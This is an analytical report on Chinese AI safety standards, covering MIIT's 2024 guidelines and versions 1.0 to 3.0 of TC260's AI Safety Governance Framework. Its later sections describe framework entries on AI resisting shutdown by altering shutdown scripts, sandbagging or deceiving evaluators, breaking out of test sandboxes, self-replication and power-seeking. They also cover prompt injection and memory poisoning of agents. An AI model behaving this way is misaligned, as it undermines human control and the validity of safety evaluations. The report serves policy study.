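# China's AI safety standards: TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and MIIT's 2024 guidelines

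## Who sets AI standards in China, and MIIT's plan of 2024

China's AI safety standards are technical documents in which ministries and expert committees set out how companies should build, test and operate AI systems. Two texts from 2024 guide much of this work. The first is a set of guidelines for a national system of AI standards, issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other bodies, which lists the subjects that need standards and sets numerical targets for 2026. The second is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published it in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. Neither text binds companies. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) calls the framework "non-binding yet helpful guidance", and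 the MIIT guidelines cover how to write standards rather than how to build AI.

Such documents matter more because China has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November 2026, when the state planning agency promised to speed up work on one. Until then, the rules come from regulations on particular kinds of service, and standards supply the detail. In April 2026, for example, the internet regulator issued interim measures for AI services that interact with users in a human-like way. TC260 is drafting a mandatory standard to match them, with basic and enhanced levels of requirements, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) by SESEC, an EU-backed project that follows Chinese standardisation for European industry. Dong Jian, one of the main drafters of the MIIT guidelines, said in an interview carried by Huanqiu's *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读*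 that standards set the threshold for entering a market and that safety standards draw technical red lines.

### The agencies

Under Article 5 of the Standardization Law, *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), one department of the State Council, China's cabinet, manages standards nationwide, while other ministries manage them within their own sectors. MIIT is one of these ministries. The national department is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which is now a second name for the market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). SAMR's *中华人民共和国国家标准公告* (2026), a notice of newly approved documents, carries both names. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI services.

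Sources describe TC260's place among these bodies differently because some address its legal form and others address who directs it. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the US standards institute ANSI, treats TC260 (in full, SAC/TC260) as a national committee, the Chinese counterpart of an international subcommittee on information security. TC260's standards become national standards when SAC approves them. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, presents the committee as a way for CAC to keep its influence over AI safety. The committee's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of CAC, according to the agenda of its spring 2026 meeting in SESEC (2026). An earlier report, SESEC (2024), puts the committee under the joint leadership of CAC, SAC and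 MIIT.

CAC is one organisation with two names. It is a state regulator as the Cyberspace Administration and a Communist Party body as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. It issued the MIIT guidelines under the Party name. Whether TC260 is described as a state committee or a Party-led one therefore depends partly on which of CAC's names is used.

Dong Jian, who drafted the MIIT guidelines, heads a research centre at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which also runs TC260's secretariat. By April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was developing over 80 more. That spring it set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC counted 89 member organisations in the group, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon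 Web Services and Siemens.

### Kinds of standard and their legal force

Chinese agencies use the word "standard" for documents with very different levels of authority, and news reports often fail to distinguish between them. The table lists the kinds that matter for AI.

| Document | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | SAC | Companies must comply |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | Voluntary; the state encourages adoption |
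| National guidance document (GB/Z) | SAC | Guidance only |
| Industry standard | A ministry, for its sector | Voluntary, like all recommended standards |
| TC260 technical document or practice guide | The committee or its secretariat | None of its own |

Under Article 2 of the law, in AppInChina's translation, mandatory standards "must be implemented", and all industry standards are recommended. A ministry such as MIIT therefore cannot make a requirement binding by writing it into an industry standard. TC260's practice guides rank even lower. The preface to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) describes them as standards-related technical documents that offer guidance on practice. The framework also has no force as a standard.

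However, calling a standard "voluntary" can be misleading. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard* discusses a recommended standard for the security of generative AI services, which TC260 says can "serve as a reference for relevant authorities". A company that ignores it does not break the Standardization Law, but may still have to satisfy a regulator who uses it to assess the company. Industry still cares whether a standard is mandatory. When CAC proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, some of those involved objected that the term had no clear definition and that binding rules could be premature.

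### The MIIT guidelines

MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) are dated 5 June 2024 and appeared on the central government's website on 2 July. MIIT issued them with CAC (under its Party name), the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) and SAC. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation in October 2025.

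The 2024 guidelines replaced SAC's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). SAC was the first signatory of the 2020 edition, which the Ministry of Science and Technology also signed. In 2024 MIIT came first and the science ministry did not sign. The text of the older edition, in AGORA's *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020), has eight parts, with entries for quantum intelligent computing and virtual reality but none for large models or agents. It set modest goals of preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021 and a first version of the system by 2023. It placed "security and ethics" across all the other parts, as the basis of a compliance system for AI. The 2024 guidelines are industrial policy with a safety component. Their general aim is "seizing the development opportunities"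 in the AI industry, and the part on safety and security is meant to provide "safety and security assurance for the development of the AI industry".

A comparison with MIIT's January 2024 draft, which the ministry's science and technology department produced alone, supports the same conclusion. The draft had six parts. The final text added a seventh, on what Chinese officials call new-style industrialization, and moved manufacturing there from the list of applications. It dropped smart homes and a target for at least 60 percent of standards projects to deal with key technologies or applications. The draft had also named an existing body, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Working Group, to guide companies and research institutes in building the system. The final version mentions only establishing and improving technical organisations. According to SESEC, MIIT published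 a plan for its own AI standards committee at about the same time, which may explain the looser wording.

The seven parts run from the general to the specific:

- Basic general purpose standards cover terminology, reference architecture, testing, management and sustainability.
- Basic support standards deal with data services, chips, sensors, compute centres and development software.
- Key technology standards form the longest part, with twelve entries that include machine learning, large models, agents and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot).
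- Product and service standards apply to robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans and services that run on AI models.
- Standards for new-style industrialization follow a manufacturer's work from design and pilot testing through production to marketing and management.
- Industry application standards get a single sentence, which lists eleven fields from smart cities to culture and tourism.
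- Safety and governance standards come last.

Most entries consist of one sentence on what the standards should regulate and another with examples. For agents, the examples include splitting up tasks, prompt engineering, autonomous operation and consensus among several agents. The document contains no technical thresholds, deadlines for individual standards or assignments of subjects to committees. An AI developer could learn from it which standards to expect, but almost nothing about what they will require.

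### What the safety part contains

Two of the document's 38 numbered headings are in the part on safety and governance. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack). CSET's translators chose between the two case by case, so the English word is only weak evidence of the intended meaning.

The guidelines' safety and security section provides for standards over the whole life cycle of AI technology, products and services. It lists basic safety and security; the security of data, algorithms and models; the security of networks and systems; management and services; testing and evaluation; safety labels; content identifiers; and the safety of products and applications. The governance section covers technical requirements and evaluation methods for robustness, reliability and traceability; technology to support governance; and ethical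 requirements from research to operation. It also lists ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethics review. This text hardly changed between the draft and the final version.

The guidelines do not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. They also do not mention shutdown, human override or dangerous capabilities. They treat autonomy as a function to develop. The key technology part lists "autonomous control" for groups of machines and "autonomous behavioral learning" for embodied AI. Some of the listed standards could still be useful, since traceability helps investigators work out what a system did and robustness testing can expose behaviour that its developers did not intend. But traceability and robustness are properties of any well-made software, and the guidelines do not connect them with systems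 that resist correction.

The omission is weak evidence about what the agencies feared in 2024, because a plan for industrial standards is an unlikely place for such concerns and CAC was working on the framework that same year. But it means that anyone drafting a standard on loss of control can cite the plan only under general headings such as "testing and evaluation".

### The targets for 2026 and the official counts

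The guidelines set three targets for 2026. China was to formulate more than 50 new national and industry standards, take part in formulating at least 20 international ones, and have more than 1,000 companies engage in what CSET translates as standards "indoctrination, implementation, and promotion". Summaries sometimes shorten this last target to companies that apply the standards. SESEC reads it more loosely, as companies that attend official publicity sessions, which would let a company count towards the target without changing its products.

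On 26 August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, told a press conference that China had formulated nearly 200 "key" AI standards (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). This figure is not directly comparable with the target, though it is about four times as large. The target covers only new standards of two specified kinds, while the count has no starting date, breakdown by kind or definition of "key". The count may well include standards from before 2024, since a database that MIIT's committee released at the end of 2025 contained about 200 domestic AI standards, close to Xin's figure.

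A rough minimum count is more informative. MIIT's committee, formed only around the end of 2024, had issued 23 industry standards by April 2026. In June, SAMR announced seven national standards on how agents connect with one another, according to Chen (2026), in *工信部：将加速“人工智能+”系列标准落地工业、交通、医疗*. That makes 30, without counting any from TC260 or the national subcommittee on AI. China has very likely passed 50, though Xin's number does not show by how much.

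The international count has similar problems. In November 2026 SAMR announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. Xinhua's English report, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), could leave the impression that all 78 exist. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang, 2026) uses Chinese words for drafting and development, which include unfinished work. The target only requires taking part in projects, though, which is less demanding than leading them. China is far past the target of 20 if work in progress counts, but the announcement does not show whether it has met the target if only published standards count.

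In these reports, neither official gave a figure for companies. MIIT's committee had more than 1,000 member organisations by April 2026, but joining a committee that drafts standards is not the same as publicising or applying them.

None of these numbers shows how much of the output concerns safety. *工信部：我国已经有近200项人工智能关键标准成功研制*, state television's report of the August press conference (Sun and Yang, 2026), lists the nearly 200 standards under governance, alongside trials of ethics review in several cities. But MIIT's committee has worked on a much broader range of subjects.

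### MIIT's own committee, and the question of a new edition

The committee, MIIT/TC1, writes industry standards for AI. Its secretariat sits at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute for telecommunications and digital policy. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that within a year of its founding, the committee had more than 800 members and eight working groups, and 88 standards had passed review in those groups. By April 2026, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*, 261 standards were at the early research or formal proposal stage. The committee's priorities were embodied AI, the evaluation of large models, the definition of what counts as the AI industry, and safety governance. One early product is a method for benchmarking embodied AI, and six companies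 completed the first round of tests. Leida Caijing's *AI制造标准征集启动，工业智能从单点应用走向流程嵌入* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the committee's working group on AI in manufacturing called for proposals for a first batch of standards, on subjects from design and inspection to supply chains.

The national subcommittee on AI, SAC/TC28/SC42, also sets AI standards. It works under SAMR, had developed more than 80 national and industry standards by mid-2025, and has an established position in the international committees. SESEC expects it and MIIT's committee to interact more and possibly to compete. A third committee, TC260, covers security. A company that sells an AI agent in China may thus find relevant standards from three committees backed by different agencies.

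No later edition of the guidelines seems to have appeared, although their target year is almost over. CSET had seen no 2025 edition when it published its translation that October. In June 2026 Fan Bin, of MIIT's science and technology department, named privacy, risk control and safety ethics among the subjects of the ministry's next standards, but Chen's report of the press conference mentions no new plan. The closest thing to a sequel is a draft standards guide that MIIT put out in August 2026, which covers only humanoid robots. *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (Zhou, 2026) describes the draft, which follows the pattern of the 2024 plan, with at least 100 key standards due by 2028 and more than 200 companies to publicise and apply them.

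## The framework's first two versions, 2024 and 2025

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists the dangers of AI one by one, most of which the MIIT guidelines do not name. TC260 published version 1.0, with an official English translation, on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) says in its opening paragraph that it aims to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and to build consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and other organisations.

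The 2025 announcement from CAC, which guided the work, tied only 1.0 to the initiative and described 2.0 as a response to a year of technical change. But Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a reprint of CAC's notice on the third version, ties both versions to the initiative. Only one of the ten governance measures in 1.0 deals mainly with international cooperation. It supports an AI governance institution within the United Nations framework and a greater voice for developing countries.

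### How version 1.0 works

Version 1.0 of the framework sorts risks into two classes of 13 each. Inherent risks come from the technology, including models and algorithms, data, and the systems that run them. Application risks come from use and are grouped under cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. The framework then lists 21 technical countermeasures and ten broader governance measures, such as labelling AI output and training safety specialists. A table at the end has a row for each risk that identifies the applicable technical countermeasures by number, while the governance measures are listed beside whole groups of risks.

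The document also has 35 guidelines for four groups. Developers should test their models regularly and be able to return commercial products to an earlier version. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities. Users in key areas, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should audit their systems. General users should read the terms of service and guard children against addiction. The closing table omits these guidelines, so developers cannot use it to look up their duties for a particular risk.

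Version 1.0 has only two classes of risk, and its second principle refers to "two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". Some later commentary gives it three. Geopolitechs, for example, lists "derivative risks" such as job losses and AI self-awareness among its contents. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that derivative risks were introduced in 2.0. The mistake is easy to make because 1.0 already had entries on social order and uncontrollable AI, which it placed under the ethical risks of application.

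The range of subjects is very wide. These five rows come from different parts of the closing table:

| Risk in 1.0 | Technical countermeasures in the table |
|---|---|
| Hallucination, where a model presents false content as fact | Better explainability; secure development standards |
| Poisoned or improper training data | Five measures, including filtering out false data and excluding data on weapons |
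| Foreign export restrictions that cut off chips, software and tools | Attention to supply chain security; tracking and repairing vulnerabilities |
| Help for non-experts in making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles | Removing features open to abuse; tracing the end use of systems |
| "Cognitive warfare" through fake news, images and video | Detecting false output; preventing abusive profiling of users; research on testing AI-generated content |

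The framework lists export restrictions as a risk alongside software backdoors and attacks on computing infrastructure, describing them as "unilateral coercive measures" by "certain countries". It evidently treats China's ability to keep building AI as part of security. Developers cannot lift an export ban, so the governance measures call for open-source technology, joint development of chips and a wider choice of suppliers.

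The table is useful as an index to the document but would mislead as a compliance checklist, because some of its countermeasures fit their risks loosely. For accidents caused by faulty AI in fields such as self-driving and medical diagnosis, it lists only 4.2.2(b), on tracing end use to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. This may be a slip for 4.2.2(a), which limits a system to its intended services. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, the table lists protecting the model from tampering, which does little to stop a hacker who uses an intact model. The instruction to keep weapons data out of training appears in the rows on improper training data and data leaks, but not in the row on weapons.

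### Loss of control in version 1.0

The last of the 26 risks is item 3.2.4(c), "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In one sentence, the framework warns that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The framework lists this under ethical risks, next to discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education. The phrase "loss of control" also appears in the entry on economic and social security, but there it means a system that fails because of misuse or an outside attack.

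The closing table lists one technical countermeasure for 3.2.4(c), which is 4.2.4(b). Under this provision, AI systems in government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The table also lists the provision for the risk to traditional social order, so the drafters are unlikely to have written it mainly for self-replicating software.

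The main weakness of 4.2.4(b) is that it applies according to where an AI system is used, while whether the system could escape control depends on what it can do. The provision would require emergency controls for a simple scheduling program in a hospital but not for a far more capable model in a consumer app or a developer's own data centre. A model able to copy itself would probably first exist in a developer's data centre. Emergency controls are also used only after something has gone wrong, and the provision includes no test that would reveal this ability beforehand.

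Two provisions elsewhere in version 1.0 partly fill this gap. Measure 5.1 calls for the registration of AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as of systems in specific industries. These systems should have safety protection throughout their life, from design and testing to maintenance. This is the only provision under which capability itself triggers an obligation, and it could apply to a model before release. But version 1.0 sets no threshold and names no agency to keep the register. The table lists 5.1 and four other governance measures against all 13 application risks, so 5.1 is not tied to loss of control in particular.

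The other provision is guideline 6.3(h), under which users in key areas should ensure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control". The next guideline adds that they should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A ministry or a power company can keep staff trained to take over, but it can't easily judge whether a model it bought would resist correction, because the developer holds the training records and the means to change the model. The guidelines for developers have no equivalent requirement for human control. The closest is a request for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods that make a model's behaviour fit human values, to keep value and ethical risks controllable.

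The framework also contains useful measures that its table doesn't include in the row for uncontrollable AI. It calls for research on explainability and error correction to prevent harm from unintended AI decisions, but the table lists this research beside the risks from models. The table lists emergency plans and drills, together with supply chains, beside the risks from AI systems.

### What version 2.0 changed

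TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. According to CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the drafting with research institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei are among the companies listed in the framework's acknowledgments, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

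Version 2.0 kept much the same order, from principles through risks and measures to guidelines. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the finer classification of risks and the new principles for grading them as the most significant changes. The third class, derivative risks, covers the wider effects of large-scale AI use, including lost jobs, pressure on energy and other resources, amplified bias, and harm to education and innovation. Part of this class is rearranged from 1.0, which had treated discrimination and social order as ethical risks of application. The total number of risks grew little, from 26 to what Sheehan and Singer count as nearly 30.

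The guidelines changed more. Version 1.0 addressed four groups of people, while 2.0 is organized by the stages of an AI system's life, from research and development to deployment, operation and use. For instance, developers should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities during deployment, and operators should keep logs once the system is running. This suits companies that build, run and use their own models, as many large ones do, because under 1.0 they had to collect their duties from several lists.

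Version 1.0 already contained some measures that some accounts credit to 2.0. Geopolitechs gives the ability to return to an earlier version of a product as an example of 2.0's more detailed guidance, and presents cooperation through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as a step beyond 1.0, but both are in the 2024 text. That text also includes the instruction to exclude data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, which Sheehan and Singer describe as one of the countermeasures in 2.0. The drafters of 2.0 did go clearly further on three subjects.

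On jobs, Framework 1.0 says only that AI is changing traditional views on employment and challenging the social order. Framework 2.0 predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" because labour loses value as a factor of production. It also warns that reliance on AI could weaken people's capacity to learn, do research and create, and that users may become emotionally dependent on systems that imitate human company.

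Another is models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Version 1.0 noted that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products built on it, and recommended open-source technology as a remedy for supply problems. Version 2.0 adds that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Its countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. That could help a company that inherits a defect, but it would not stop a criminal from deliberately retraining a working model.

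Version 2.0 describes how AI could help extremists develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reproduces the passage. Broad training data contains basic theory about these weapons, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and feeds them to the model as it answers, can help extremists turn that theory into a capability. Excluding weapons data from training doesn't prevent a system from retrieving weapons documents later. To address that risk, the framework relies on controls over the end use of AI.

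### Loss of control in version 2.0

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, regards extreme risks as one of the most important updates in 2.0. In his view, 2.0 brought existential risks, including weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, into policy considerations. Version 1.0 had already listed both, but 2.0 covers them at greater length.

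The 2025 version describes the risk much as the 2024 version did. AI might still acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. The new version adds a cause, a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence. The English translation in the Tsinghua CISS glossary says AI "may" undergo such a leap, while the Chinese is slightly more cautious and says only that one can't be ruled out. The entry also seems to have moved from application risks to the new class of derivative risks, where Geopolitechs puts AI self-awareness.

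The countermeasures are more specific in 2.0, which suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" instead of unspecified emergency measures. Presumably, a circuit breaker would halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control would let an operator intervene manually.

Version 2.0 also adds a governing principle, "trustworthy application and prevent loss of control", to the four in 1.0. The principle is to prevent uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity" and to keep AI always under human control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) retains it. An appendix to 2.0 on the fundamental principles of trustworthy AI opens by calling for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". In 1.0, comparable wording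 about human control appeared only in the guidelines for users in key areas.

Developers now have a role too, and should regularly test whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The glossary's English version states that they "will be required" to do this, but the Chinese version states only that they test regularly, and the document is non-binding, so it cannot require the tests.

Testing is probably the most important of these additions. A circuit breaker or a stop button works if the operator notices the problem in time and the system still runs on machines the operator controls. In the scenario in 2.0, AI has acquired outside resources and copied itself, so stopping the original might leave the copies running. Tests before release could catch this ability while the model is still in one place. Version 2.0 goes beyond naming the danger to naming kinds of safeguards, but its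 passage on testing does not specify which abilities developers should look for, what result should stop a release, or who should see the findings.

In these documents, "loss of control" can refer to people misusing knowledge they get from AI or to AI itself escaping human control. The weapons entry in 2.0, titled "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, uses the first meaning. Li Qiang, who wrote the Tsinghua CISS glossary entry, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature and put both meanings under one heading. Li's own definition covers any system that fails to follow the objectives people intended, or that people cannot effectively oversee and interrupt, which would include a badly designed trading program. Counting how often the phrase occurs would therefore exaggerate the attention Chinese drafters give to AI that takes power for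 itself.

### The grading scheme

Measure 5.1 of version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, but did not define the grades. Version 2.0 has five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The risk level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Version 2.0 calls for regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, so a health authority and a transport authority could set different thresholds.

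Two invented systems show how the factors work. The first is a town library's chatbot that picks from prepared answers about opening hours. A few hundred people use it each week, and a mistake means a wasted trip for someone. Every factor is at the bottom of its range, so the risk is low. The second is an agent at a provincial electricity company that forecasts demand and switches power lines without human approval, on a grid serving 30 million people. It operates critical infrastructure, acts on its own judgement and affects a whole province. A regulator would probably call the risk major or extremely serious, but would need more detailed rules from the energy sector to choose between those two levels.

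Systems that score high on one factor and low on the others are harder to grade. Suppose the developer of the electricity agent has finished training it but has not yet sold it to anyone. The agent's level of intelligence is the same as before, but it has no users and no application. SESEC reports that TC260's planned national standard on this subject is for grading AI applications, which suggests that an unreleased model would rank low or fall outside the scheme, even if it could copy itself from the developer's laboratory to other machines.

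## Version 3.0 of 2026 and the turn to AI agents

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework, in Chinese with an English translation, on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week. It keeps version 2.0's three factors for grading risk. The larger changes are in its account of what an AI system might do, even while its developer is still testing it.

### Reasons for the revision

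In the preface, TC260 attributes the revision to advances in AI over the preceding year. Models improved at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, while agents improved at using tools and working across applications. Products such as work assistants and phones with built-in agents then brought these abilities to the general public. Now that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", TC260 sees two immediate dangers. Automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders of computer networks, and failures in cyberspace could spread to the physical world.

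The preface to Version 3.0 says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively, with one improvement helping to produce the next. It calls for attention and vigilance because the speed and direction of this trend might exceed what people can foresee and control. Version 2.0 said only that a sudden leap in intelligence could not be ruled out. A trend should be easier to govern than a leap because it can be measured, for example by how much of a laboratory's research its own models carry out. The preface proposes no such measure and no point at which developers should stop.

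Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites the warning in a column that urges the United States and China to slow their race. Chinese officials have not drawn that conclusion from it. The opening of section 1 calls the promotion of innovation the first priority. In the month of the release, China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated approach to slowing frontier AI as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

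### Who drafted it

CAC again guided the work. The emergency response centre CNCERT had organised the drafting of 2.0. According to the notice on 3.0, which Xinhua reprinted, TC260 organised the drafting this time, and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre also took part. The organisations' names suggest that policy researchers and regulatory support staff have replaced incident responders.

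The change may be smaller than it looks, because the notice does not name the other research institutes and companies, and CNCERT could be among them. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, described the participants in 2.0 in nearly the same general terms, as professional institutions, research organisations and leading enterprises.

### Loss of control in version 3.0

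Loss of control, which had a single entry in 1.0, appears in at least five places in 3.0.

| Place in 3.0 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Opening of section 1 | Research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks |
| Principle 1.5 | Agents whose behaviour goes out of control; human control at all times |
| Opening of section 2 | Escape from human control, as a derivative risk |
| 2.1.1(d), inherent risks of models | Models that take permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or refuse instructions |
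| 2.2.3(c), application risks | Agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative |

Principle 1.5 keeps its title from 2.0 but now singles out agents. It calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control. Lee reports that Xi Jinping used almost the same words in Washington later that month. The principle in 2.0 also referred to the survival and development of humanity. In 3.0 that phrase is in principle 1.1, which lists threats to human survival, along with harm to the public interest and to national security, as risks that require prompt measures.

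The call for rules on catastrophic risk is cautious and limited to active research on norms that could win consensus. Principle 1.4 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China initiated, so Chinese officials might want to negotiate the norms there. Version 1.0 had supported a governance institution within the United Nations framework. Geopolitechs had predicted in 2025 that CAC would let the new organisation represent China and its allies abroad.

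The most important change is item 2.1.1(d), "behaviour that departs from expectations". It covers the risk that a model, to complete a task or reach a goal, may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. Unlike the entries on uncontrollable AI in 1.0 and 2.0, this item requires neither self-awareness nor a wish for power. A model could behave this way because breaking a rule helps it finish an ordinary task.

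Version 3.0 lists this behaviour among the inherent risks, next to hallucination, and so treats it as a defect of the model rather than a result of how customers use it. This corrects the weakness of version 1.0, which tied its countermeasure to where a system was used. A defect in the model exists before anyone deploys it, and the developer is best placed to find it.

A box under the item describes three kinds of case, which the drafters attribute to industry reports without naming a company or a model:

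- Some models did not stop when a user ordered them to shut down. They altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued with the task.
- Others recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside.

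The last of these resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The box does not mention the incident.

These cases are directly relevant to the stop controls and regular tests that version 2.0 recommended. A stop button is of little use if the model can rewrite the script behind it, and a test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Version 3.0 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety evaluations.

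Engineers can solve the problem with stop buttons fairly simply by putting the control on a part of the system that the model has no permission to change. Hidden abilities are harder to deal with because evaluators would need tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, or methods that examine its internal workings instead of its answers.

Version 3.0 also compares closed and open models in an entry on unreliable safety mechanisms. The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. Anyone can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards. The developer also cannot repair every copy already in circulation. This matters for loss of control because a developer who discovers dangerous behaviour after publishing the weights cannot withdraw them.

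### The risks of agents

The application risks in 3.0 begin with those from agents, which are grouped under four headings. To see how the four differ, suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, calendar and payment card to arrange business trips.

The first entry covers identity and permissions. A thief could steal the agent's login details, or the company could grant it unlimited spending when it only needs to buy train tickets. The entry on reasoning and planning covers an agent that misunderstands an instruction, drifts from the task or follows a goal planted by an attacker, perhaps through a hidden instruction in an email. The entry on tool use lists hijacked or poisoned tools and false data in their replies, such as invented prices from a booking service. The entry on memory covers what the agent retains between tasks. It might store a fraudulent bank account number and pay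 into it months later, or leak passport details from an earlier trip.

Most of these entries describe attacks on an agent or careless management of one, as one might expect from a cybersecurity committee. Familiar security methods apply to them, including narrow permissions, verified identities and checks on third-party software. The entry on planning is the main one that concerns what an agent does on its own initiative. Version 3.0 covers disobedient models under inherent risks and autonomous attacks under cybersecurity, so a company that reads only the section titled "agents" would miss much of what it says about loss of control.

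Chinese specialists sort the risks similarly. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports that Ren Kui of Zhejiang University, speaking at the 2026 China National Computer Congress, listed risks in identity and interaction, reasoning and planning, memory and data, and tools and execution. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of Ant Group, said that security specialists never worry about how bad an agent is, because they see it as clever but childish and very easy to mislead. On this view, the main danger comes from whoever misleads the agent.

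Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the same congress about a case that fits this view less well. One of his students asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside an isolated environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. In Xu's account there was no attacker, and no sign that the agent was seeking power. The case is closer to item 2.1.1(d) than to stolen credentials, and better identity checks would not have prevented it, though tighter permissions might have.

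One speaker at the congress proposed four limits on autonomy. Under these limits, AI may plan by itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not expand them, and call tools but not widen its own permissions. The limit on self-improvement is more specific than the warning in the preface of 3.0, because it specifies a decision that people should make. It would still be hard to apply where an AI system writes much of the code for its successor and people approve changes they do not fully understand.

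### Robots and cyberattacks

Embodied AI has its own heading, again with four entries. Sensors may misread the world because of deliberate interference or a sudden change of light. A hallucination that would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot may injure someone in a factory or an operating theatre. Robots that care for people or keep them company can encourage emotional dependence, and responsibility for an accident may be unclear. The entry on groups of machines covers warehouses, connected vehicles and drone swarms, where one machine out of control (in the ordinary engineering sense) or one flaw in a shared protocol can set off a chain of failures.

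Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, sees the separate headings for agents and embodied AI as a sign of a structural change in governance. He told CCTV News that in the internet age people carried real-world behaviour into virtual space, whereas agents now act in virtual space and affect the physical world. That shift explains why 3.0 puts software agents and robots next to each other, although the technical measures they need have little in common.

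Version 3.0 distinguishes between cyberattacks by people using AI and attacks that AI launches without an order. Someone with little skill can now direct a complex attack in plain language, while defences built on fixed rules and known samples risk becoming ineffective. The framework adds that uneven progress in AI affects the balance of cybersecurity capabilities, presumably between countries as well as companies.

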